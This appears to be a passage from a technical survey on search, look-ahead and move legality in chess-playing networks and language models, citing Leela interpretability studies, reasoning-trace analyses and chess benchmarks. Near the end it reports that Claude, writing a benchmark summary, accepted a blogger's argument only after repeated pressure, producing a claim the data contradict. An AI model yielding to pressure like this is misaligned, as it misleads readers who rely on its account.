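The same effect occurs in chess without an explicit vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models only on games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. They explain that a low temperature acts as a majority vote among the players in the training data. One player's blunder is often a move that most others would avoid, so choosing the most common move removes it. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, possibly because their moves were less varied.

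A vote therefore removes errors that differ from sample to sample but keeps errors that most samples share, such as the losing capture. If each move were a single token, greedy decoding would also produce that capture, with about a hundredth of the compute needed to sample 100 votes.

### Adding an evaluator

*Best-of-n* selection draws n answers, has an evaluator score each one and returns the answer with the highest score. It can select the winning move even if that move appears only once and others are more common. With a perfect evaluator, the chance of playing the quiet move is 1 − 0.92ⁿ, or 57% with 10 samples and 98% with 50. A winning move with a probability of 0.001 would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of appearing.

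A higher temperature can help best-of-n by making the candidates more varied. A temperature of 2 raises the quiet move's probability from 0.08 to about 0.12, and its chance of appearing in 10 samples from 57% to 71%. The capture's probability falls to 0.33, but it would still win a vote. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) describes the same contrast between best-of-n, which benefits from any probability on the right answer, and voting, which needs that answer to be the most probable one.

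Real evaluators are imperfect, so each extra candidate is another chance for an overrated move to get the highest score. Bay and Yearick note that a perfect evaluator would recover every correct answer that appears, while one that favors common answers does no better than a vote. Learned evaluators perform somewhere between these two.

Chess networks give an idea of how much a good evaluator recovers. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it. Each program played in three ways: with its policy network alone, with its value network alone, and with 400 simulations per move. A value network can choose a move by scoring the position after each legal move, which amounts to best-of-n with every legal move as a candidate. These are the Elo ratings:

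| Program | Policy alone | Value network alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Scoring every move once with the value network closed 31% of the gap between policy and search for AlphaZero, and 22% for Leela. It closed more of the gap on tactical puzzles, where AlphaZero solved 56% with its policy, 82% with its value network and 96% with search.

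The search used more computing time, since 400 simulations involve many more evaluations than scoring about 35 legal moves. But extra time would not have helped best-of-n much, because once a fixed evaluator has scored every legal move, more samples only repeat the same moves and scores. Best-of-n also relies on the evaluator to detect that the capture loses from the position right after it, while a tree search can examine the opponent's replies before choosing a move.

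## Can a language model look ahead without a search program?

In *external search*, a separate program runs a tree search and calls a language model for moves or values. In *internal search*, the model does the searching itself, either in the calculations behind a single move or in reasoning it writes out first. Developers can also train a model on the results of earlier searches so that it needs less search when it plays.

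### Chess without a search tree

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network can play without an outside program to examine replies. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position. At a twentieth of a second each, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move. It is a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, but it can't read or write ordinary text.

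Ordinary code lists the legal moves, runs the network once for each, and plays the move with the highest estimate, so this "searchless" player can't make an illegal move. As with best-of-n, the network has to detect any refutation without trying out the opponent's replies.

The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move (95.6%), and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had occurred in its training data. In blitz, a fast form of chess, it reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site it reached only 2299, nearly 600 points lower and more than 400 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates it was trained on. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two ratings may differ because people often resign lost positions while programs play on, because people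 and programs seldom play each other, and because the network's occasional tactical errors may be more damaging against programs.

Resignations matter because the network was bad at finishing won games. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, so the network learned no preference between mate in three moves and mate in five. It also kept no record of its plans, so it could start one mating sequence, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or even lose a winning position. To solve this, the researchers used the chess engine Stockfish. When the network's five best moves all had estimates above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. The researchers also added code to recognize a move that would repeat the position a third time, since a FEN doesn't contain earlier positions. The Lichess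 ratings therefore measure the network with a little outside help, not the network alone.

A network like this has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of calculation for every move, however hard the position is. In smaller tests with the number of parameters held constant, a network with 8 layers solved 79.5% of puzzles, compared with 54.7% for one with 2 layers. Ruoss and colleagues point out that successive layers could carry out successive steps of a search. But going from 16 layers to 32 brought no improvement, and a puzzle score can't show what the layers compute.

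### Future moves inside Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for future moves in the activations of Leela's policy network, which they ran without its usual tree search. This network is also a transformer and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version did not.

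In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook checkmates on h4. If Leela's network looks ahead, information about the rook move should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers changed one detail of the board so that the network preferred a different move. They ran the network on both boards, copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the normal one, and measured how much less likely the right move became.

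The square where the third half-move ends (h4 in this puzzle) was unusually important. Copying its activations in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to cut the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Copying those of the most sensitive other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move ends, would have cut it only to about 37%. An *attention head*, a part of the network that passes information between squares, often carried information from the third half-move's square back to the first's. Removing that one link, out of about 1.5 million, would have cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the square where the third half-move would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

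This is strong evidence that information about a future move influences the present one. However, Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. They also chose puzzles that are hard to solve without look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves. Information about the seventh was weak but detectable. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela's output did not clearly favor either of two good first moves. Disrupting the squares in one line often made the network favor the other, even when the disrupted square belonged to the third half-move. This suggests that the network compares the two lines, although Cruz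 concludes that the tests can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the network's calculations in more detail and describes them as "parallel reasoning".

A network can also find the right move internally and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each of Leela's layers into move probabilities, as if the network ended there. In 8,648 puzzles, some earlier layer gave the winning move the highest probability but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Most required a sacrifice, but Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found much the same signs of look-ahead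 as in the puzzles Leela solved.

Their explanation is that the last layers favor safe moves. This preference usually helps, and the full network is about 600 Elo points stronger than its second-to-last layer. To test the explanation, they changed the activations to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had gotten wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

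Even a small amount of outside search would have helped. In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose, so comparing the two positions would have favored the winning move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search from Leela's training on the same puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move.

None of these results carries over directly to general language models. Leela receives the whole board, with a separate input position for each square, and can output only legal moves, whereas a chatbot has to work out the board from text. Jenner and colleagues say they can't draw immediate conclusions about large language models from their findings. A general model can play fairly well without writing out its reasoning. Ruoss and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, continue game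 records, and it reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. But that rating doesn't show whether the model looked ahead.

### Reasoning written out as text

Many current language models write a long *reasoning trace* before they answer. In a game, the trace can closely resemble a tree search, with candidate moves, likely replies and returns to earlier positions. It also serves as a memory, so the model can do more calculation on a hard position by writing more.

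A search program gets each new position from a rules engine, while a language model has to work out the position from its own text, and a mistake can invalidate the rest of the line. The program also has the complete list of legal moves, so it can eventually try a reply that looks absurd. The model's written analysis includes only the moves it happens to generate.

The program's backup step, which lowers a move's value when the search finds a refutation, is just as important. A language model could write down the same refutation and still play the move, because no separate step forces it to lower the move's value.

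Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether models use the lines of play they write out. They chose a version of four-in-a-row in which pieces can go anywhere on a 4-by-9 board, because models are less likely to have memorized it than chess. They held a tournament among 27 models and had GPT-5 convert 9,696 reasoning traces into search trees. The traces came from only 14 of the models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release summaries instead of full traces.

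In their traces, the models looked an average of 1.8 half-moves ahead, with a range of 1.0 to 3.5 across models. An earlier study had estimated four to six half-moves for human players, although it inferred their search from the moves they made. Models that considered more first moves tended to win more games. Once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves considered, looking further ahead had no measurable effect.

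The researchers then tried to predict each model's choices from its own trees using two methods. Minimax passed values back from the deepest positions, while a shallow method scored only the position right after each candidate move. The shallow method made better predictions for every model. When only one method was right, it was the shallow one 1,236 times and minimax 512 times.

In a more direct test, they deleted parts of the traces from three models and had each model choose again:

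| Deleted text | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0–2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32–60% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the most-discussed rejected move | 0–1.2% |
| The final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

The written reasoning clearly affected the move, but nearly all of the effect came from the first assessment of each candidate. Deleting the deeper lines might change little because the paragraph about the first move may already reflect them. However, the prediction results also suggest that the deeper lines had little effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that a transformer may be unable to pass values back reliably through a long text. Ignoring deep lines may also be sensible if the positions in them are often wrong. Their results come from one game and exclude the leading closed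 models, so stronger models may make better use of what they write.

Training changes how models write out their analysis. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, made written chess analysis broader but hardly any deeper. The models proposed better moves for both sides and returned to earlier lines more often, but they still struggled with positions that required a long line. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) found that a model trained first to name the best move and then with reinforcement learning played well, but its written reasoning didn't match its move. Training on sequences of several moves produced similar strength and reasoning that matched the move. DeepMind has also trained a model to write out whole search trees.

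### Queen: training on the results of search

AlphaZero's network improves by learning from the visit counts of its searches. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) applies a similar idea to written analysis. Its model, Queen, has about 4 billion parameters and combines two existing networks. A Leela network reads the board, and SmolLM3, a small general language model, writes the analysis. New layers between them give SmolLM3 access to Leela's activations at every token.

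The researchers first trained these connecting layers on questions that a program could answer exactly, such as which piece is on a square, which moves it can make, or what the board would look like after up to eight given moves. They then trained the model on several thousand analyses written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. This early version had a rating of 1782 and still recommended weak and illegal moves. To improve it, they ran seven rounds of the following loop:

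1. The current model analyzes a position and proposes three moves. If Stockfish considers all three mistakes, its own choice replaces the worst one.
2. The model separately analyzes the position after each of the three moves.
3. If one of those analyses recommends a mistake, the loop starts again from that position, with a limit of five attempts.
4. Otherwise, another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three analyses into a new analysis of the original position. It explains why one move is best and what is wrong with the others.
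5. Stockfish compares the main lines of the old and new analyses at the point where they first differ. If the new line is better there, the new analysis joins the training data.

Each round used roughly 150,000 to 285,000 of these examples. Each round trains the model to write, from the original position alone, what it previously found only by analyzing the positions one half-move later. In the next round, its analyses of those later positions already include some look-ahead, so information from further ahead can gradually reach the analysis of earlier positions. Bhaskar and colleagues compare this to a Bellman update, which recalculates a position's value from the values of the positions that can follow it. When Queen plays, it writes a single analysis and makes the recommended move, with no program trying out alternatives.

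The rating after each round was 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and finally 2697. Each figure comes from only 32 games, four against each of eight chess programs, so its standard error is roughly 80 to 90 points if draws are ignored. Chance could therefore explain the drop in the fifth round, but not the total gain of 915 points.

To see how much the model depended on Leela, the researchers replaced Leela's network with a written list of the pieces and their squares. They used the early version, rated 1782, because repeating all seven rounds would have been expensive. Without Leela, it lost all 32 games and was rated 514, the lowest rating the test could give. If draws are ignored, a player with a true rating of 1500 would also lose all 32 more than half the time. The puzzle results are more informative. The early version's first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9% of puzzles with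 Leela but only 9.7% without it. A version that kept Leela but skipped the question training also lost every game, and its first move avoided a serious mistake in only 1.3% of puzzles.

Queen owes much of its strength to Leela, a chess network rated 2987 on its own, as Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) says. The article puts Leela's contribution at 2,183 points by subtracting 514 from 2697, but those ratings belong to different versions of Queen, and nobody removed Leela from the finished one. Queen doesn't simply copy Leela's first choice. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, the two agreed 46.2% of the time.

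Queen's main lines are less impressive than its first moves. Here are the results on 1,000 tactical puzzles:

| Model | First move sound | Whole line sound |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% |

When Queen's first move was sound, the rest of its line was sound about 75% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini and 79% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Some of this gap may be because Queen got the first move right in harder puzzles. Still, Queen seems better at recognizing a good move than at working out why it is good. To find out whether its written analysis affects its choice, someone would need to delete parts of the analysis, as Chen and colleagues did with other models.

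### How strong are general language models now?

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested general models at high reasoning effort, against the same eight programs. They tied the ratings to the Lichess scale through the known strength of Leela networks:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster on Lichess (blitz) | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
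| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 |
| Stockfish, 10 positions per move | 1978 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 |

A rating above 2000 would make a general model a strong club player. Stockfish plays at about that level when limited to 100 positions, a tiny fraction of what it normally examines in a second. Gemini's lead of 130 points over GPT-5.6-Sol is too small to be sure of after 32 games each, but Queen's lead of almost 500 over Gemini is much more certain. Queen's "grandmaster" rating is still only an estimate, because Queen has not played people under these conditions, and the two ratings of Ruoss and colleagues' network show how much that can matter.

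More games would be expensive, since one game with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost more than $15. Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched in 2025, does play many more, but mostly between language models. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe its rules. On each turn, a model receives the position as a FEN and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, the program says only that the move is invalid, without explaining why. The model then has three retries, and it loses the game if all of them fail. Each pair of models plays 40 games, half with each color. These are some of the ratings from early 2026:

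| Model | Game Arena rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |

The weakest model in the group has a rating of 0, so Gemini 3 Pro's 1325 means it was rated 1,325 points above that model, which is not equivalent to 1325 on Lichess. By Stockfish's evaluation, the models were about even in the opening, and a gap opened between them in the middlegame. They may have recalled common openings from their training text, which would hide differences in skill until the positions became unfamiliar.

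In November, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported newer Game Arena results for 39 models. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon had a rating of 1648 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1459. The weakest model's rating is again set to zero, but the group of models is different, so the gap between 1325 and 1648 doesn't measure progress since early 2026.

Older ratings are even harder to compare. In 2025, the LLM CHESS study rated o3 at 758 with low reasoning effort, while Game Arena later rated o3 at 1009. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a much older model, was rated 1755 against programs on Lichess. These differences come mainly from the opponents and rating scales, so they are not evidence that OpenAI's models became far worse at chess.

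Specialized programs remain well ahead of language models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced Game Arena, predicted that engines such as Stockfish "would beat every frontier model without a doubt." On Queen's scale, Stockfish limited to 3,000 positions per move would still be a heavy favorite over Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Should any of this be called search?

Some researchers say no. Chen and colleagues cite Kambhampati and others (2024), who argue that generating text one token at a time can't support the systematic search and backtracking that planning requires. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, is less critical in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), but also contrasts language models with engines. Kelly writes that the models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" to reduce the number of moves they need to consider, much as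 people do.

Others point out that reasoning models have done well in mathematics and competitive programming, which seem to require planning several steps ahead. Ruoss and colleagues see their chess network as evidence that a large transformer can learn an approximation of a search algorithm, and they object to calling such networks "mere" pattern recognizers.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as search. Leela's network searches in many puzzles if search means that possible future moves help decide the present one. A stricter definition requires comparing alternatives systematically and passing the results back. There is only limited evidence that Leela's network does this, and the four-in-a-row models mostly did not, even though their traces looked more like search.

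One practical test of whether a model can look ahead is to change the game. A search program can adapt to a new starting position or goal once its rules engine has the new rules, although it may need a different value function to play well. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes such a test on a chess network without search. The network mostly made legal moves in positions very unlike its training data. It adapted its strategy only partly in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and in Horde, which gives one side many pawns instead of the normal pieces. Against people on Lichess, though, it played Chess960 almost as well as normal chess.

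Another test is to allow more computation. A tree search can use extra time to examine more positions, while a single pass through Leela's network always involves the same number of layers. A language model can use more computation by writing longer reasoning, and this does help. In the four-in-a-row tournament, the open model GPT-OSS-120B won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. But Chen and colleagues attribute this advantage mainly to considering more first moves, rather than looking further ahead.

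## Can either system guarantee legal moves?

AlphaZero and the searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues can't play illegal moves, because both pick from a list of legal moves that ordinary code generates. A chatbot that writes its move as free text has no such guarantee, however well it plays.

### The guarantee comes from the rules engine

A player is *legal by construction* if it can choose only from a list of moves that a correct rules engine has generated. MCTS meets this condition because it adds each node to its tree by applying a move from the engine's list for the parent node's position. When time runs out, it plays a move that leads from the root to one of the root's children, and all of those moves came from the engine's list for the current position. Its move is legal whichever child it picks, so a search with a terrible value function would play badly but legally, as would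 a program that picked from the list at random.

The guarantee holds only if the engine implements the rules correctly. If a programmer forgets that a king may not castle through an attacked square, the search will sometimes castle through one. A rules engine written as code by a language model may contain mistakes too. Programmers check a chess engine by having it count every possible sequence of moves up to some length and comparing the totals with known values. From the starting position there are 20 sequences of one half-move, 400 of two, 8,902 of three and 197,281 of four. The engine must also have the current position. If it misses the opponent's last move, it will list the legal moves for an outdated position.

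AlphaZero's network does not rule out illegal moves by itself. It has an output for each of 4,672 possible chess moves, most of which are illegal in any given position. The program sets the probabilities of the illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

A programmer can do the same with a language model. The program could calculate the model's probability for every legal move and play the most likely one. Or it could give the model a numbered list of legal moves, ask it to choose one, and play a random legal move if the reply doesn't identify one of them. Both methods guarantee legal moves without tree search.

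### MuZero uses the rules only at the root

MuZero learns its own model of the game and separates the guarantee of legal moves from the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2020) describes its network, which has three parts. The first turns the current position into a set of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a move and produces the next hidden state. The third produces a policy and a value for each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for real positions.

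MuZero gets the list of legal moves only at the root of its search tree, where it excludes all other moves. Deeper in the tree, a simulation could move a rook through a pawn, and the learned model would still return a hidden state and a value. The search can also continue past checkmate, because nothing in the tree marks the end of the game. The network learns in training to keep predicting the final result from there on.

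These impossible lines do little harm in practice. MuZero trains on games that contain only legal moves, so its policy soon gives illegal ones very little probability, and the search rarely visits them. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and played slightly better in Go. Every move it plays is legal because it chooses from a list of legal moves at the root, even if the search considered illegal moves further ahead. Without that list, it could play illegal moves, and how often it did would depend on how well its network had learned to avoid them.

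A solver with a rules engine proves that a forced win exists by finding one. MuZero loses this guarantee, because a forced win in its search tree may include a move that the rules of the real game forbid.

### How small error rates add up

For a model that writes its moves freely, legality is a rate. If each move is legal with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of making n moves without an illegal one is pⁿ. Even a high rate leaves many games with an error:

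| Legal moves | Games without an error, 40 moves | Games without an error, 100 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 45% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 99% |

A model that plays a legal move 99% of the time will therefore make at least one illegal move in about a third of its 40-move games. To finish 95% of those games without an illegal move, it needs to play legal moves about 99.87% of the time.

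In practice, illegal moves cluster. A model may play legally in ordinary openings but make repeated illegal moves in a strange endgame. If 1% of all moves are illegal but they all occur in a tenth of the games, 90% of games contain no illegal move, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Clustering therefore means that a given rate of illegal moves affects fewer games, as long as the model gets only one attempt per move.

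### Why retries help less than expected

Most chess tests for language models allow several attempts per move, and here clustering has the opposite effect. Suppose a model always plays legally in 98% of positions but only half the time in the other 2%. Its overall legality is 99%. If errors were independent, four attempts per move, as in Game Arena, would all be illegal about once in 100 million moves. But the errors all occur in the difficult 2% of positions, so the true rate is 0.02 × 0.5⁴, or once in 800 moves. At that rate, the model would lose about 5% of 40-move games through illegal moves.

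With greedy decoding and an unchanged prompt, a language model that outputs an illegal move will output the same move on every retry. A retry can produce a different move only if the model uses random sampling or the prompt includes new information.

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, provides some evidence on how large the effect is. Tang gave several small models 600 positions from checkmate puzzles and recorded how often they produced a legal move in one attempt and at least one in ten attempts. ChessGPT, in two versions, is a model that other researchers trained on chess games and websites, starting from the general model RedPajama. The last column shows what ten independent attempts would achieve:

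| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | 99.5% | over 99.999% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3% | 94.8% | over 99.999% |
| RedPajama 3B | 19.3% | 50.8% | 88% |
| OpenLLaMa 3B | 5.5% | 51.5% | 43% |

ChessGPT-Chat failed to produce a legal move ten times in a row in about one position in 19. If the attempts were independent, this would happen in about one position in 1.8 million. OpenLLaMa did better than independence predicts, probably because the single-attempt and ten-attempt tests used different settings. Tang ran the ten attempts at a temperature of 0.7 but does not give the temperature for the single attempts. A difference in temperature is unlikely to explain ChessGPT-Chat's result, because its rate of legal moves per attempt would have had to fall from 76% to about 26%.

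Tang also tried answering each illegal move with a complete list of the legal ones. RedPajama then produced a legal move within ten attempts in 95.3% of positions, up from 50.8%. In the other 4.7%, it failed all ten attempts despite being given the list.

### When the legal moves are available on request

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could finish a game of chess. The model plays Black against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. Every turn begins a new conversation with no record of the game, and the model has three commands: show the board, list all the legal moves, and make a move.

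The model loses if it goes through ten exchanges without moving, or if it fails three times within one exchange to give a valid command. A game that reaches 100 moves is a draw. Each model played 30 games. On average, they ended like this:

| End of the game | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Model failed to follow the instructions | 71.9% | 24.4% |
| Draw | 24.6% | 30.2% |
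| Model won by checkmate | 0.7% | 45.4% |
| Random opponent won by checkmate | 2.8% | 0.0% |

The published averages of 71.9% and 24.4% fit the individual results only if they include 35 models that scored zero, all of which lost every game by failing to follow the instructions. Kolasani and colleagues say the averages cover the 44 models that scored above zero, but those models' results average only about 41% and 9%. The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models is large with or without those 35 models.

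These percentages include failures other than illegal moves. Across 76 models, 62% of faulty replies were text that the program couldn't read as a command, and 38% were illegal moves. A model could lose by explaining its plan at length without giving a command. Illegal moves were still common, averaging 75 per 1,000 moves. Sometimes a model asked for the list of legal moves and then chose a move that wasn't on it.

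Results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, suggest that much of its trouble was with format. On its own, it finished 62% of its games and scored 32%, counting draws as half. Kolasani and colleagues then had a GPT-4.1 model read its proposals, along with two from GPT-4.1 mini, and write the final command. This combination finished every game and scored 63%. Reducing the number of commands also helped o4-mini. When the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, and the only command left was to make a move, its score at low reasoning effort rose from 73% to 97%.

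Removing the list lowered Grok 3 Mini's score more than o4-mini's. With the board in FEN and no way to look up the legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score at low effort fell from 63% to 37%, while o4-mini's fell from 95% to 87%. With 30 games per setting, o4-mini's drop could be due to chance.

A model could follow the rules and still play badly. Qwen2.5-Max played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random and never lost through an instruction failure, but it drew 29 and lost one. OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, won all 30.

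### With and without the list

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, measured legality more directly. They took 1,000 positions from games between language models and asked each model for one move, either with a list of the legal moves in the prompt or without it. In most tests the model received the board as a FEN. In "blindfold" tests it received only the moves played so far, as a conversation that averaged 47 turns. These are some of the shares of moves that were legal:

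| Model | Input | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Board | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| o3 | Moves only | 98.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Board | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Moves only | 94.7% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Board | 97.5% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Moves only | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Board | 96.2% | 9.8% |

Without the list of legal moves, o3 plays a legal move 98% of the time. If it had a single attempt per move and its errors were independent, it would get through only 45% of 40-move games. Under the same assumptions, DeepSeek-R1, at 82.5%, would almost never reach the end. ChessArena's games, however, allow five retries before a forfeit.

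Listing the legal moves in the prompt makes a model much more likely to choose a legal move, but does not guarantee it. DeepSeek-R1 chose a legal move in all 1,000 positions of one test, but it chose moves outside the list in the blindfold test. A model that makes no errors in 1,000 independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as 0.3%, which would affect about 11% of 40-move games.

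The blindfold results show how hard it is to work out a board from text. The two reasoning models made many fewer legal moves when they had to reconstruct the position, while GPT-4.1 did about as well as before. Liu and colleagues read the models' answers and found that GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move instead of reconstructing the board. The reasoning models tried to reconstruct it and made more mistakes in longer games.

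Knowing the legal moves of one piece is easier than choosing a legal move for the whole position. When Liu and colleagues named a square and asked for the piece on it and all its legal moves, GPT-4.1 identified the piece 98% of the time, and 89% of the moves it listed were legal. When it chose a move without a list of legal moves, 72% of its choices were legal. One possible reason is that an error about the board often matters most for the moves a player most wants to make, such as captures and checks.

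Training can make a language model play legal moves more often. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chess text and on analyses from stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with a separate reward for legality. Without the list of legal moves, its rate of legal moves rose from 9.8% to 87.6%. DeepMind's MAV model, which trained on far more chess, plays legal moves almost every time without a rules engine. But rewarding legal moves in training only makes illegal ones less likely, so it can't guarantee legality the way AlphaZero's list does.

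In ChessArena, a player that picks random moves from the list of legal moves was rated 1524, above Qwen3-235B (1483) and far above Seed-Coder-8B (1009), even though both models had the list in their prompts. Liu and colleagues explain that models ranked below the random player mainly because they forfeited games, which the random player never does.

### Low coherence and high ratings

ChessBench, another benchmark, scores models on "coherence". This is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games that contain no illegal move. The following figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the benchmark's results that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July:

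| Model | Coherence | ChessBench Elo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 1029 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 1119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 1149 |

Other ratings of Gemini 3.1 Pro are about 1,000 points higher. Bhaskar and colleagues rated it at 2201. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online leaderboard, lists it at 2178 after 18 games, and 99.7% of its moves were legal at the first attempt.

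The 99.7% legality rate and the coherence of 0.81 are closer than they look, because coherence counts whole games and a single illegal move fails the entire game. With independent errors and 40 moves per game, 99.7% legality would give a coherence of about 0.88, and a coherence of 0.81 corresponds to about 99.5% legality. Eighteen games of that length contain only about 720 moves, so 99.7% means roughly two illegal moves, and one or two more would account for the difference. Illegal moves also affect the leaderboard's rating less, because the leaderboard allows one retry before a forfeit.

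Forfeits from illegal moves can explain only a small part of the 1,000-point gap in ratings. A coherence of 0.81 means that at most 19% of Gemini's games contained an illegal move. If all of those games became losses, a player that would otherwise score 50% would score about 40%, a drop of 67 Elo points, and one that would otherwise score 90% would score 73%, a drop of about 210. Most of the gap must come from differences in the opponents, the rating scales, the prompts and the amount of reasoning.

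In its summary, Claude instead argues that language models play weakly because they fail to keep track of the board. That would be hard to reconcile with the table, where GPT-5.4 is the most coherent of the three models and has the lowest rating. Another reason for caution is that Claude first disputed the blogger's argument and accepted it only after repeated pressure, according to the blog post that published the summary, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026).

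The summary also reports that giving Claude Opus (version unspecified) a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. ChessArena also found that a list helps. Even with the list in the prompt, more than a quarter of Claude Opus's moves were still illegal.

### Making illegal moves impossible

A model may output a move that isn't on the list of legal moves in its prompt. *Constrained decoding*, or output masking, prevents this by changing the decoding procedure. At every step, it checks which tokens could still lead to an allowed answer and sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a probability of zero. For example, if the legal moves are a1a2, g1f3 and g1h3, and each square is a single token, the first token must be "a1" or "g1". After "g1", the next must be "f3" or "h3".

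The mask must come from the current position. A fixed rule that a move consists of two squares, each with a letter from a to h and a digit from 1 to 8, would guarantee the right format but allow thousands of illegal moves. So the program needs a rules engine, as MCTS does, to update the list of legal moves after every turn. The language model can then play only legal moves, like AlphaZero.

Masking can distort the model's preferences. Suppose White has a rook on a1, a knight on b1 and a pawn on a3, so the rook's only legal move is to a2. The model overlooks the pawn and wants to play the rook to a8. It also considers a knight move:

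| First token | Probability | Legal share of second tokens |
|---|---|---|
| a1 (rook) | 0.60 | 0.10 (a2) |
| g1 (knight) | 0.40 | 0.90 (f3) |

Without a mask, the model plays the rook move a1a2 with probability 0.06 and the knight move g1f3 with probability 0.36, and the rest of the time its move is illegal. Keeping only the legal moves and rescaling would give the rook move a probability of 0.06/0.42, or 14%, and the knight move 86%. But the mask works one token at a time. It allows both "a1" and "g1" as first tokens because each can lead to a legal move, and the program chooses "a1" 60% of the time. The only legal move is then a1a2, so the program plays it 60% of the time instead of 14%.

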